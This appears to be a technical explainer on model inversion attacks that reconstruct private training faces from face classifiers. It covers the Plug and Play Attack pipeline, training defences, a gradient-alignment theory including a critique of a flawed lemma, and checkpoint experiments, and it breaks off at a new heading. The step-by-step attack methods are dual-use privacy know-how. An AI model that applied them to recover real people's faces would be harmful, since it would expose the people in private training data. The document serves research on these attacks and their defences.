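# Training Face Classifiers to Resist Model Inversion, and What It Costs in Accuracy

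## How a face classifier can reveal the faces it was trained on

A face classifier is a neural network trained on labelled photographs of a fixed list of people to recognise which of them a new photograph shows. The training photographs are often private. In a model inversion attack, someone who has the trained network but has never seen those photographs uses the network's outputs and gradients to produce recognisable images of the people on the list. Researchers have developed training methods that make the network less useful for this attack, but most of these methods also make it somewhat worse at recognising faces.

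### Scores, probabilities and loss

For an input image $x$ the classifier computes one number for each person on its list. These numbers are the class scores, or logits; with $C$ people there are $C$ of them, $o_1, \dots, o_C$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{o_j}}$$

Each $y_c$ lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to 1. The classifier's answer is the person with the largest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence.

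The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is $-\log y_c$ for a photograph of person $c$. A classifier for 530 people that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 6.3 on every photograph, while one that gives the right person a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in directions that lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct person's logit is $y_c - 1$, so it approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident in the right person. This is harmless during training but causes problems for an attacker who uses the same loss.

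The softmax output covers a fixed list of people, with no entry for "someone else". The classifier therefore assigns probabilities over the known names even to a photograph of a stranger, and one of those names ranks highest.

### Turning the classifier around

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to fit a fixed set of photographs, but an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust an image until the classifier gives a chosen person a high score. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack that does this with faces. An earlier attack on a drug-dosing model had tried every possible value of the unknown input, which is infeasible for an image of about 10,000 pixels, so the 2015 attack used gradient descent. It started from a blank image, computed how changing each pixel would affect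 the classifier's confidence in the target person, adjusted all the pixels slightly to raise that confidence, and repeated this up to 5,000 times.

The attacker wants gradients because they save many queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the classifier is differentiable and the attacker can run it privately, one backward pass gives the slope of the classifier's score with respect to every number. An attacker who could only submit images and read scores would need about 150,000 queries to estimate the same slopes by changing one number slightly at a time, and would have to repeat them at the next step.

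Fredrikson and colleagues attacked small models trained on the faces of 40 people. Reconstructing a face from the simplest model, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, took 1.4 seconds on average. They showed the reconstructed faces to paid crowd workers, who had to pick the person out of five photographs or answer that the person was absent. The workers answered correctly about 75% of the time, compared with a little under 20% for guessing. Reconstructions from two networks with hidden layers were fainter or blurrier, even though both networks recognised the 40 people more accurately than the simple classifier did.

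The pixel attack fails on deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran it against three of them in *The Secret Revealer*, and a separate classifier's top prediction was not the intended person for any of the resulting images. The attacked networks still classified these meaningless patterns as the intended people. Many arrangements of pixels raise a deep network's score for a person, but very few of them look like a face.

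Their remedy was to search only among faces. They trained a generative adversarial network on public photographs of people who were not on the private list. Such a network has two parts: a generator $G$, which turns a short vector $z$ (the latent code) into an image, and a discriminator $D$, which scores how real an image looks. The attacker then leaves the pixels alone and adjusts the latent code, looking for the $z$ that minimises

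$$-D(G(z)) - 100\,\log y_c(G(z))$$

The first term penalises unrealistic images and the second rewards a high probability for person $c$. The gradient runs back from the classifier's score to the pixels, then through the generator to the latent code. This last step discards anything in the pixel gradient that the generator cannot produce. With this change, the separate classifier's first guess was the intended person for 28% of reconstructions from a VGG16 network, 44% from a ResNet-152 and 46% from a specialised face recognition network. Faces produced from the public data alone, without the attacked network, scored 0%, so the information about the person came from that network.

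That attack worked on images of 64 by 64 pixels. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard high-resolution method, the Plug and Play Attack, or PPA. It uses StyleGAN2, a publicly available generator pre-trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr, so the attacker does not need to train anything for a new target. The attack has three stages.

1. *Selecting starting points.* The attacker draws 2,000 random latent codes (5,000 for the larger of the two usual face datasets), generates a face from each, and runs the faces through the target model. For each person on the list the attacker keeps the 200 codes whose faces already score highest.
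2. *Optimising.* The attacker adjusts each of the 200 codes by gradient descent for 50 to 70 steps. At every step a random crop of the image goes into the classifier, which discourages solutions that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels.
3. *Selecting results.* The attacker cuts 100 random patches from each finished image, averages the target person's probability over them, and keeps the 50 images with the highest average. Almost every finished image scores near 1.0 when whole. Images that merely fool the classifier tend to lose their score once cropped.

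In the second stage PPA replaces cross-entropy, because the slope $y_c - 1$ vanishes just when the image needs its last refinements. The replacement is the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry. Let $u$ be the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and let $v$ be a vector with 0.9999 in the target person's place and zeros elsewhere. The loss is

$$\operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

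The loss stays steep near the target because the denominator approaches zero as the vectors approach length one. Struppek and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognizes 530 people and measured what each part of the attack contributes by removing it. The full attack reached 93.95%, compared with 90.25% with random starting points, 80.46% without the final selection, and 76.02% with cross-entropy.

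Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidently Wrong* that the target model's outputs guide all three stages. Training that distorts those outputs can therefore spoil the choice of starting points, the gradient, and the choice of results.

### What the attacker has

White-box access means the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can run it as many times as they like, and can compute gradients through it. Struppek and colleagues justify this assumption by citing hacks, leaks and data breaches, and cloud providers who could turn malicious. The attacker also knows that the classifier handles faces, and roughly how the developer cropped and sized the photographs. The attacker has no private photographs and doesn't need to know who the people on the list are.

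Model inversion is harder, but still possible, when the attacker has less access to the classifier. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a 2024 survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, describes some methods that need only the confidence scores, such as a genetic algorithm that searches for better latent codes, and others that need only the predicted name. These methods require more queries or the training of a stand-in model.

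White-box access also limits which defences are useful. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the reported confidences weakened their attack, but an attacker who runs the model privately can read the unrounded values. Protection against such an attacker has to be in the weights, so the developer must add it during training.

A white-box test tests only one attack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) treats the measured leakage as a lower bound, because a low figure can mean either that the model is private or that the attack failed.

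According to an older argument, some leakage is unavoidable. Zhang, Jia and colleagues define the predictive power of a sensitive feature, such as the shape of a face, as the gain in the log-probability of the right label when the model can use that feature. They prove that if one model has at least as much of this power as another for every label, then the distribution of features that an ideal attacker would infer from it is at least as close to the true one. Put simply, a classifier that relies more on people's appearance reveals more about it. The theorem concerns the best possible attacker, who also has a good idea of how faces vary in general. An attack that uses gradient descent may not recover everything this attacker could, so a defence can hinder such attacks without removing the information from the model.

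### What comes out

A successful attack usually yields a likeness of the person and rarely a copy of one photograph. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a police sketch artist and say that recreating the original pictures is not the aim. Their generator could hardly do so anyway, since it produces whole heads with backgrounds while the private photographs show tightly cropped faces. The survey by Zhou and colleagues likewise finds that attacks generally recover representative examples or attributes, and Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, call the results "class-representative samples". The harm is that a viewer could recognise the person, though details of individual photographs, such as clothing or camera position, mostly stay hidden.

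Differential privacy, the best-known formal privacy guarantee, limits how much any single training record can influence a model. A reconstructed likeness draws on what the model has learned about a person from many photographs, so limiting each photograph's influence does not necessarily hide the face. Zhang, Jia and colleagues could not train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy, so they tested their attack on handwritten digits instead. The attack still beat reconstruction from public data alone, even at strict privacy settings, and tightening the guarantee helped little. This is weak evidence about faces, because they are very different from digits.

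Several other attacks resemble model inversion in name or aim. Membership inference, described in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), has a narrower goal, which is to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Two more attacks are easy to confuse with model inversion because they also produce a reconstructed picture.

Gradient inversion is an attack on federated training, where several parties train one model together by sharing weight updates instead of data. An attacker who sees an update computed on a small batch of images tries to reconstruct that batch by searching for images that would have produced the same update. This requires the gradient of the training loss with respect to the *weights*, captured during training. A model inversion attacker needs only the finished model and computes gradients with respect to the *pixels*.

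Model inversion can also mean reconstructing a face from a stored embedding. In many face authentication systems, the network turns each photograph into a vector, the embedding, instead of choosing from a list of names, and the system stores one vector for each enrolled user. A thief who obtains these vectors can train a second network on public faces to turn them back into pictures. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) use the term this way in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, and cite earlier work reporting success rates above 90% on unprotected embeddings. The victim need not have appeared in the training data, and the remedy they propose is to process the stored vector cryptographically, without retraining the network. Results on this problem are therefore weak evidence about recovering training faces from a classifier, and vice versa.

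### Datasets, networks and measurements

Nearly all the high-resolution evidence on defences comes from two collections of celebrity photographs. FaceScrub covers 530 people. It is distributed as a list of web links, many now dead, and Struppek and colleagues could retrieve only 37,878 of its 106,863 images. They warn that a significant share are mislabelled or low-resolution. Their split leaves about 64 training photographs per person. CelebA holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, from which researchers take the 1,000 people with the most images. That gives 27,034 photographs for training, about 27 per person, and 3,004 for testing. CelebA is the harder task because it has more people and fewer photographs of each.

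The target models are standard image networks. VGG16, which appears in the older low-resolution experiments, is a plain stack of layers. ResNet-152 has connections that add a layer's input to its output. In DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. Developers of high-resolution targets usually start with weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and continue training on the faces.

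Test accuracy is the share of held-out photographs of the same people, usually a random tenth of the data, that the target model labels correctly. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, the evaluator, assigns to the intended person. Unless a source states otherwise, it counts only the evaluator's top prediction; some sources also report whether the person is among the top five. By chance, the top prediction would be right about 0.2% of the time on FaceScrub and 0.1% on CelebA. The evaluator is usually an Inception-v3 network trained on the same private photographs, and it replaces the human viewers used in 2015. The target model can't be used to score the reconstructions because the attack has already pushed its confidence to nearly 1.0 on good and bad images alike. Different evaluators can give different results for the same images.

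Feature distance measures likeness without classifying a reconstruction as the right or wrong person. A pre-trained face network, FaceNet, turns each image into a vector. The distance from each reconstruction to the nearest private photograph of the intended person is then averaged over all reconstructions, and a smaller distance means a closer likeness. For PPA against ResNet-152, Struppek and colleagues report 0.72 on FaceScrub and 0.74 on CelebA. Two real photographs of the same person are on average 0.63 apart on FaceScrub and 0.66 apart on CelebA. This comparison slightly favors the attack, because reconstructions are compared with only the nearest photograph, while the distances between real photographs are averaged over all of them.

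Even without any defence, results vary a good deal between research groups. The table gives the percentages for undefended ResNet-152 classifiers attacked using PPA with its standard settings.

| Source | FaceScrub, test accuracy | FaceScrub, attack accuracy | CelebA, test accuracy | CelebA, attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 93.7 | 92.7 | 86.8 | 80.6 |
| Zhang, Lan and colleagues | 96.4 | 85.9 | 91.8 | 73.3 |
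| Smith and colleagues | 94.3 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 45.9 |

On CelebA, the attack succeeds almost twice as often against one group's undefended classifier as against another's. Each group trained its own models, and differences in training and photo preparation probably explain much of the gap. A defended model can therefore be safely compared only with an undefended model from the same group. An attack accuracy of 46% against a defended model would look like a large improvement over the first row but no improvement over the third.

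Test accuracy measures closed-set identification, in which every test photograph shows someone on the list and the model only has to choose the right name. A phone that unlocks for its owner performs verification. It decides whether two photographs show the same person by checking whether their embeddings are similar enough to pass a threshold, and it must work for people who weren't in the training data. A watchlist camera must handle an open-set problem, because most passers-by are on no list and the system has to reject them, typically by refusing any match whose confidence is too low. If a classifier loses four points of test accuracy on FaceScrub, it has become worse at choosing among 530 known people, but its performance at verification or at rejecting strangers has to be measured separately.

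## Theory: which part of a gradient carries information about a face

When an attacker searches through a generator, the classifier's gradient reaches the latent code only after passing back through that generator, which filters it. Peng and colleagues analyzed this filtering in a 2025 NeurIPS paper and hypothesized that a classifier leaks more when more of its gradient lies along directions in which the generator can change a face. If they are right, developers could protect people by training classifiers whose gradients point in other directions. The filtering follows from ordinary calculus, but the hypothesis needs further assumptions, and the proof behind the training method used to test it contains an error.

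### How the generator filters a gradient

An image is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a latent code $z$ is a list of $k$ numbers, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. At an image $x = G(z)$, the generator's Jacobian $J$ is a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Column $i$ gives the rate at which each colour value changes as the $i$-th number in $z$ increases.

As $z$ varies, the generated images form a curved $k$-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible images. At each image, the directions along this surface make up the tangent space. The columns of $J$ span this space, provided that no column is a linear combination of the others.

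Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the latent code is

$$\nabla_z L = J^\top g$$

Each entry of this vector is the inner product of $g$ with one column of $J$, which is the rate at which the loss changes along one of the generator's own directions. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta J^\top g$ from the code, and the image then changes by approximately

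$$G(z - \eta J^\top g) - G(z) \approx -\eta\, J J^\top g$$

The right-hand side is a combination of the columns of $J$, so the image moves only within the tangent space. Any part of $g$ orthogonal to that space contributes nothing to $J^\top g$. The loss falls by about $\eta \lVert J^\top g \rVert^2$, so a pixel gradient orthogonal to the tangent space does not reduce the loss, however large the gradient is.

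Take an "image" of three pixels and a generator with two latent numbers that cannot change the third pixel:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\5\end{pmatrix},\quad J^\top g=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad JJ^\top g=\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest entry of the gradient, 5, has no effect on the step. The first entry grows from 1 to 4 because the first latent number moves its pixel twice as far. Mapping the gradient to the latent code doubles this entry, and mapping the result back to the image doubles it again. PPA uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each entry of the latent gradient before taking a step. This changes the mixture of columns, but the image still moves only along the tangent space.

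An attack on raw pixels has no such filter, so it would add the 5 to the image in full. Peng and colleagues found that the pixel gradients of ordinary face classifiers look mostly like noise, under both cross-entropy and the Poincaré loss. This is a plausible reason why the 2015 pixel attack produced meaningless patterns on deep networks.

### The alignment score and its chance level

Because $JJ^\top$ stretches some directions more than others, it is a poor instrument for measuring how much of a gradient survives. Peng and colleagues therefore compute an orthogonal projection. A singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as $J = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length one and $\Sigma$ holds the stretching factors. The first $k$ columns of $U$, written $U_k$, span the same tangent space as the columns of $J$ without the stretching. The matrix $P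 = U_k U_k^\top$ keeps the tangent part of any vector exactly as it is and deletes the rest. The alignment score is

$$\mathrm{AS}(g) = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the three-pixel example, $Pg = (1,1,0)$, so the score is $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{27}$, or about 0.27. The tangent part has about 27% of the gradient's length and about 7% of its squared length.

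Even a random vector typically scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$. By symmetry, each of the $d$ dimensions holds on average $1/d$ of the vector's squared length, so a subspace of $k$ dimensions holds on average $k/d$. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, had already used the same ratio and baseline to study which explanations of image classifiers make sense to people.

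For colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, $d$ is 12,288. Peng and colleagues estimate the tangent space at each training photograph with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses each photograph to 256 numbers, four for each cell of an 8 by 8 grid, and the decoder expands them back into an image. The decoder's Jacobian has 12,288 rows and 256 columns, so the chance level is $\sqrt{256/12{,}288} \approx 0.144$. The attacks use other generators, each with its own chance level.

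| Source of the tangent space | Image size | $d$ | $k$ | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a small generator | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 100 | 0.090 |
| Conditional GAN, which also receives a label | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 128 | 0.102 |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 256 | 0.144 |
| StyleGAN | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 512 | 0.058 |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3,136 | 0.144 |

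A score of 0.15 is no better than chance when measured with the autoencoder, but more than two and a half times chance when measured with StyleGAN. Raw scores can also mislead when image sizes differ. Bordt and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits from 32 to 256 pixels a side, which left the manifold essentially unchanged but cut the chance level from about 0.1 to 0.012. The scores of every kind of gradient they measured also fell.

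Peng and colleagues recorded the score while attacking undefended classifiers. One experiment attacked a VGG16 using a DCGAN as the generator, and another used PPA with StyleGAN to attack a ResNet-18. In both, the scores stayed flat and only slightly above chance while the classifier's confidence in the intended person rose.

### Does a low score hurt the attacker?

In the same paper, PPA reached 86% attack accuracy against an undefended ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, so gradients that score barely above chance can still guide a successful attack. The filtering argument helps to explain this. A low score means that most of the gradient's length lies off the manifold, but the generator removes that part without harming the attack, and a larger step size can make up for the short tangent part that remains.

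The score matters more if the wasted part is noise. Suppose the gradient is a useful part inside the tangent space plus noise spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. The generator removes most of the noise but lets through a fraction $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its length, which mixes with the useful part. A score close to chance then means that the useful part is small compared with the surviving noise, while a score of twice chance means that the useful part is roughly 1.7 times as long as that noise.

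If the off-manifold part is instead a fixed pattern at right angles to every direction the generator can produce, none of it passes through the generator. The alignment score can then be very low even though the part that survives is perfectly clear. Peng and colleagues present the link between alignment and leakage as an intuition to test, and the geometry alone does not prove it.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a gradient must lie in the tangent space to be informative to a human, but that this is not sufficient. They point out that a random vector drawn from the tangent space scores 1 but has no relation to the classifier. On a face manifold, a gradient that only turns the head or changes the lighting would also score 1 without revealing who the person is.

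In the same paper, Bordt and colleagues construct a two-class problem and a classifier that makes no test errors, yet whose gradient lies inside the tangent space for nearly half of the examples and is perpendicular to it for nearly half. Perfect accuracy therefore does not determine alignment, and lowering alignment need not, in principle, reduce accuracy. The example is artificial, so experiments are needed to show whether training on faces can lower alignment without reducing accuracy.

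The theory does predict that classifiers with poorly aligned gradients are less robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) considers classifiers whose output changes less when an image moves off the manifold than when it moves along it. Their gradients must lie approximately in the tangent space because their slopes in off-manifold directions are small. Conversely, a classifier with poorly aligned gradients reacts strongly to changes that take an image off the manifold, which an adversary can exploit with tiny alterations. In line with this, Bordt and colleagues found that training on adversarially altered digits raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.68.

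Smith and colleagues caution that two different manifolds are involved. Peng and colleagues measure alignment with the images the attacker's generator can make, while Srinivas and Bordt are concerned with the data distribution.

### Direction and size

The attacker's loss depends on the image only through the class scores $o_1, \dots, o_C$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j}\, \nabla_x o_j$$

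The loss gradient is a weighted sum of input gradients, one for each person on the list. For cross-entropy the weights are simple. Let $q$ be the target vector, with 1 for the intended person $c$ and 0 for everyone else, so that the loss is $-\sum_j q_j \log y_j$. Since $\log y_j = o_j - \log \sum_m e^{o_m}$, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j} = y_j - q_j$$

The gradient of the softmax cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. The formula holds for any target vector whose entries sum to 1, including one with negative entries, as in the negative label smoothing defence.

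With the ordinary target, the weight is $y_c - 1$ for the intended person and $y_j$ for each of the others. Regrouping the terms separates the gradient's size from its direction:

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-y_c)\left[\nabla_x o_c - \sum_{j\neq c} r_j \nabla_x o_j\right], \qquad r_j = \frac{y_j}{1-y_c}$$

The bracket compares the intended person with a weighted average of the rivals, weighted towards those with the highest predicted probabilities. A step against the loss gradient raises the classifier's score for the intended person relative to these rivals. The factor in front depends only on the classifier's current confidence in the intended person.

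An attack can fail because the gradient points in the wrong direction or because it is too small. If the bracket points away from the face manifold, little of it passes back through the generator to the latent code. If $y_c$ is already close to 1, the whole gradient is tiny whatever its direction, because the factor $1 - y_c$ is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.01 at 0.99, and 0.0001 at 0.9999. The alignment score doesn't reflect this shrinkage, because the factor cancels when the projected length is divided by the total length. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) describes a further problem under negative label smoothing, where the gradient's direction keeps changing from one step to the next.

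Gradient shrinkage is a problem for the attack because poor reconstructions can also reach high confidence. Struppek and colleagues ran the attack twice from the same poor starting image, once with cross-entropy and once with the Poincaré loss. Both runs ended with high confidence, but the face kept its original features with cross-entropy and became a better likeness with the Poincaré loss.

*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) reports measurements of the gradient's length relative to its length at the first step. The length fell quickly to zero with cross-entropy loss, but stayed much steadier with a loss that maximises the margin between the intended person's class score and the others.

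A defence can make the problem worse by spreading high confidence over the wrong faces. Zhang, Lan and colleagues mapped a classifier's confidence in one person across a slice of the generator's latent space. High confidence appeared only in a small region around that person for an undefended classifier, but covered broad regions of other people's faces for three defended ones. Attacks on the defended classifiers reached near-maximal confidence early, but the distance to the nearest private photograph barely fell before the gradient faded.

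### Training a classifier to align its gradients

To test their hypothesis, Peng and colleagues needed classifiers that differed in alignment. The attacker's loss gradient doesn't exist at training time, so they worked on the input gradients at the private photographs. Their reasoning was that a weighted sum of well-aligned gradients would also be well aligned. The training objective, averaged over the photographs, is

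$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{\lVert P\,\nabla_x o_i\rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x o_i\rVert}$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term, the average alignment score of the $C$ input gradients. The minus sign rewards alignment, so this training is meant to make a classifier leak more. Peng and colleagues leave the reverse, lowering alignment as a defence, to future work.

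The method is expensive. Storing the tangent spaces for about 2,700 photographs of 100 people took roughly 30 gigabytes at 64 by 64 pixels, and at 224 by 224 pixels the Jacobian for each photograph would have about 150 times as many entries. The sum also requires a separate projection for every person on the list. Peng and colleagues therefore add up the input gradients first and project only once:

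$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} - \beta\,\frac{\lVert P\sum_{i}\nabla_x o_i\rVert}{\lVert \sum_{i}\nabla_x o_i\rVert}$$

They justify this surrogate by claiming that the score of the summed gradient is never higher than the average of the individual scores. If this held, raising the summed gradient's score to 0.9 would guarantee an average of at least 0.9. But the lemma in their appendix assumes that all the input gradients have the same length.

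This condition is not enough. A counterexample in two dimensions has gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with the first axis as the tangent space. Each gradient has length $\sqrt{2}$ and a score of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so the average score is also about 0.71. Their sum, $(2,0)$, lies entirely on the first axis and has a score of 1, which is higher than the average, contrary to the lemma.

The error is in the last step of the proof. Write $g_i$ for the individual gradients, $a$ for their common length, and $s$ for their sum. The proof correctly shows that

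$$-\frac{\lVert Ps\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert} \;\geq\; -\frac{\sum_i \lVert Pg_i\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

It then replaces $\lVert s\rVert$ on the right with $Ca$, which is at least as large, and keeps the direction of the inequality. Dividing by a larger number makes the fraction smaller, and the minus sign then makes the result larger, so the replacement does not preserve the inequality in general. It is valid only when all the gradients coincide or when none has any tangent part. A weaker bound does follow, in which the score of the sum is at most $Ca/\lVert s\rVert$ times the average score. That factor grows without limit as the gradients cancel one another.

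The sum can score higher or lower than the average. For $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the average score is again 0.71, but the sum is $(0,2)$, which scores 0. The surrogate is therefore a heuristic, and only measurement can show whether it aligns the gradients that matter.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the image to every class score changes all the scores' input gradients but none of the probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss doesn't change either, because its weights $y_j - q_j$ sum to zero and the shared part cancels.

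Suppose a classifier for two people has the input gradients $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, with the first axis again as the tangent space. Each gradient scores above 0.99 and their sum scores exactly 1, so both versions of the objective are almost fully satisfied. But the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to their difference, $(0,2)$, and scores 0. Every weighted sum is guaranteed to lie in the tangent space only if every input gradient lies entirely in it.

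Some attacks don't cancel the part of the gradient that all the people share. Peng and colleagues tested the objective with one that maximises the intended person's class score directly, so its gradient is $-\nabla_x o_c$. Training with the surrogate did raise alignment during these attacks. As alignment increased, attack accuracy first rose slightly and then fell.

Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest why an input gradient might resemble a face. The softmax formula is consistent with reading each $o_c$ as the logarithm of how probable an image is among pictures of person $c$, up to a constant. If so, the input gradient points towards more typical pictures of that person, and an attacker can follow it to the most typical one. Ordinary training does not enforce this reading, because adding any function of the image to every $o_c$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. When they trained a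 classifier of everyday objects to fit the reading more closely, its gradients became more structured, but its test accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

### Why poor alignment does not prove that the information is gone

An alignment score depends on the classifier, the generator, and the images that the attack visits. Peng and colleagues attacked VGG16 classifiers trained on CelebA in three ways, and the attack with the conditional generator had the highest scores. They suggest that this is because it uses label information. Different generators have different tangent spaces, so one attacker's generator may keep a gradient direction that another's discards.

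An attacker can also reduce the noise in a gradient without changing the classifier. Peng and colleagues averaged the loss gradient over 50 slightly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of each image. Noise that differs between copies tends to cancel, while the part of the gradient that they share remains. Averaging also removes noise inside the tangent space, which the generator cannot filter out. It raised attack accuracy from 35% to 63% against a ResNet-152 trained with BiDO, a defence that limits how strongly a network's internal features depend on its input. The classifier's weights were the same in both attacks, so the first attack scored lower because it was weaker, not because the information was missing.

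Zhang, Lan and colleagues changed only the scale of the outputs, dividing all the class scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. This softens the probabilities but keeps the ranking of people, so predicted names and test accuracy stay the same. As they raised the temperature from 4 to 35 for the defended classifiers, attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%.

This is good evidence that false confidence had been hiding recoverable information, but weaker evidence about shrinking gradients. PPA's standard Poincaré loss divides the class scores by the sum of their absolute values, so a constant temperature cancels out. If the attack kept this loss, as in the paper's main experiments, the temperature did not affect the optimisation steps, and the improvement must have come from the choice of starting points and final images, where PPA ranks candidates by probability.

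The recovery was also incomplete. The same attack reached 90% against the undefended classifier, even though the softened classifiers were slightly less confident than it was about strangers' faces. The defences may have removed some information, or they may have obstructed the attack in a way that changing the temperature cannot undo.

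## Checkpoints of one model: gradient alignment, accuracy and leakage

If the alignment hypothesis is right, an attacker should recover better faces from a classifier after training moves its gradients towards the face manifold. Peng and colleagues tested this within single models by continuing to train ordinary face classifiers with an objective that rewards alignment, and saving the weights at intervals. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, has a different alignment score. This training is the opposite of a defence, and a rise in leakage would support the hypothesis.

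### How the classifiers changed

The target models were a VGG16 and a FaceNet, a network designed for recognising faces. Both could already recognise 1,000 people in CelebA photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Peng and colleagues adapted each model to 100 of those people with 20 epochs (passes through the training photographs) of ordinary training, then trained it for 30 more epochs with the alignment objective at a constant learning rate.

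Before the extra training, the input gradients had alignment scores of about 0.15 for the VGG16 and 0.18 for the FaceNet, against a chance level of about 0.144. Both scores rose steadily during the extra training, while test accuracy gradually fell in both networks. Drawn as pictures, the gradients looked like noise at first but began to show recognisable facial structure. A deeper residual network, IR152, behaved the same way.

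Peng and colleagues measured leakage by attacking the checkpoints using StyleGAN and a loss that directly maximises the intended person's class score. They made 100 reconstructions of each person. The table gives their results for the FaceNet, with accuracies in per cent.

| Checkpoint | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.175 | 96.53 | 77.92 | 1,452 |
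| Model A | 0.253 | 94.92 | 79.68 | 1,414 |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.75 | 80.76 | 1,408 |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.80 | 69.72 | 1,614 |

The feature distance uses the evaluator's own features, so its scale differs from that of the distances near 0.7 reported for PPA.

Training aligned the gradients on the private photographs, and this alignment carried over to the generated images that an attacker uses. When Peng and colleagues ran inversion attacks targeting 25 people, the loss gradients of Model B had clearly higher alignment scores than those of the undefended model.

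### Why leakage rises and then falls

Between the undefended model and Model B, the alignment score nearly doubled and attack accuracy rose by 2.8 points, although test accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The reconstructions were also about 3% closer to the private photographs. Lower test accuracy would normally make a classifier leak less, so it cannot easily explain the increased leakage, but better alignment can. This comparison is the experiment's strongest support for the hypothesis.

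The rise is small, however, and Peng and colleagues attacked each model only once. Each attack produced 10,000 reconstructions but covered only 100 people. If the reconstructions of one person mostly succeed or fail together, a 78% figure could move by about four points by chance. Attacking the same people each time removes some of this noise from the comparison. The IR152 results also rose and then fell, which makes a fluke less likely.

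The test accuracies are probably noisy too. The accuracies of Models A, B and C match 243, 240 and 235 correct answers out of 256, to two decimal places. If the test set was that small, Model A classified only three more photographs correctly than Model B. The overall fall of nearly five points is less likely to be noise, especially as it appeared in all three architectures.

Attack accuracy then dropped by 11 points between Model B and Model C, even though the alignment score kept rising. Peng and colleagues suggest that excessive alignment makes the classifier generalise worse, which leaves less for the attack to exploit. A classifier that is worse at telling people apart gives the attacker poorer guidance, even if its gradients point along the face manifold.

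Model C has both the highest alignment score and the lowest test accuracy, so its results cannot separate the effect of alignment from that of accuracy. The higher alignment might still have helped the attacker, but less than the lost accuracy hindered the attack. Alternatively, increases in alignment might have stopped helping at a score between 0.34 and 0.41.

The training objective might also be responsible. A face-like direction that raises everyone's score at once can satisfy the objective, and an attack that maximises one person's class score could follow that direction to a more typical face without getting closer to the right person. Repeating the attack with cross-entropy would test this, because an increase shared by all the scores cancels out.

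To separate alignment from accuracy, the experiment needed an ordinary classifier of the same 100 people with a test accuracy of about 91.8%, attacked in the same way. Peng and colleagues did examine checkpoints from the ordinary training of a VGG16 on 1,000 people, but report only their alignment scores. The scores stayed roughly steady as test accuracy varied, whether measured at the training photographs or during an attack. A change in accuracy therefore does not by itself change alignment much, but these measurements do not show how much leakage changes with accuracy.

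### What a loss of accuracy does on its own

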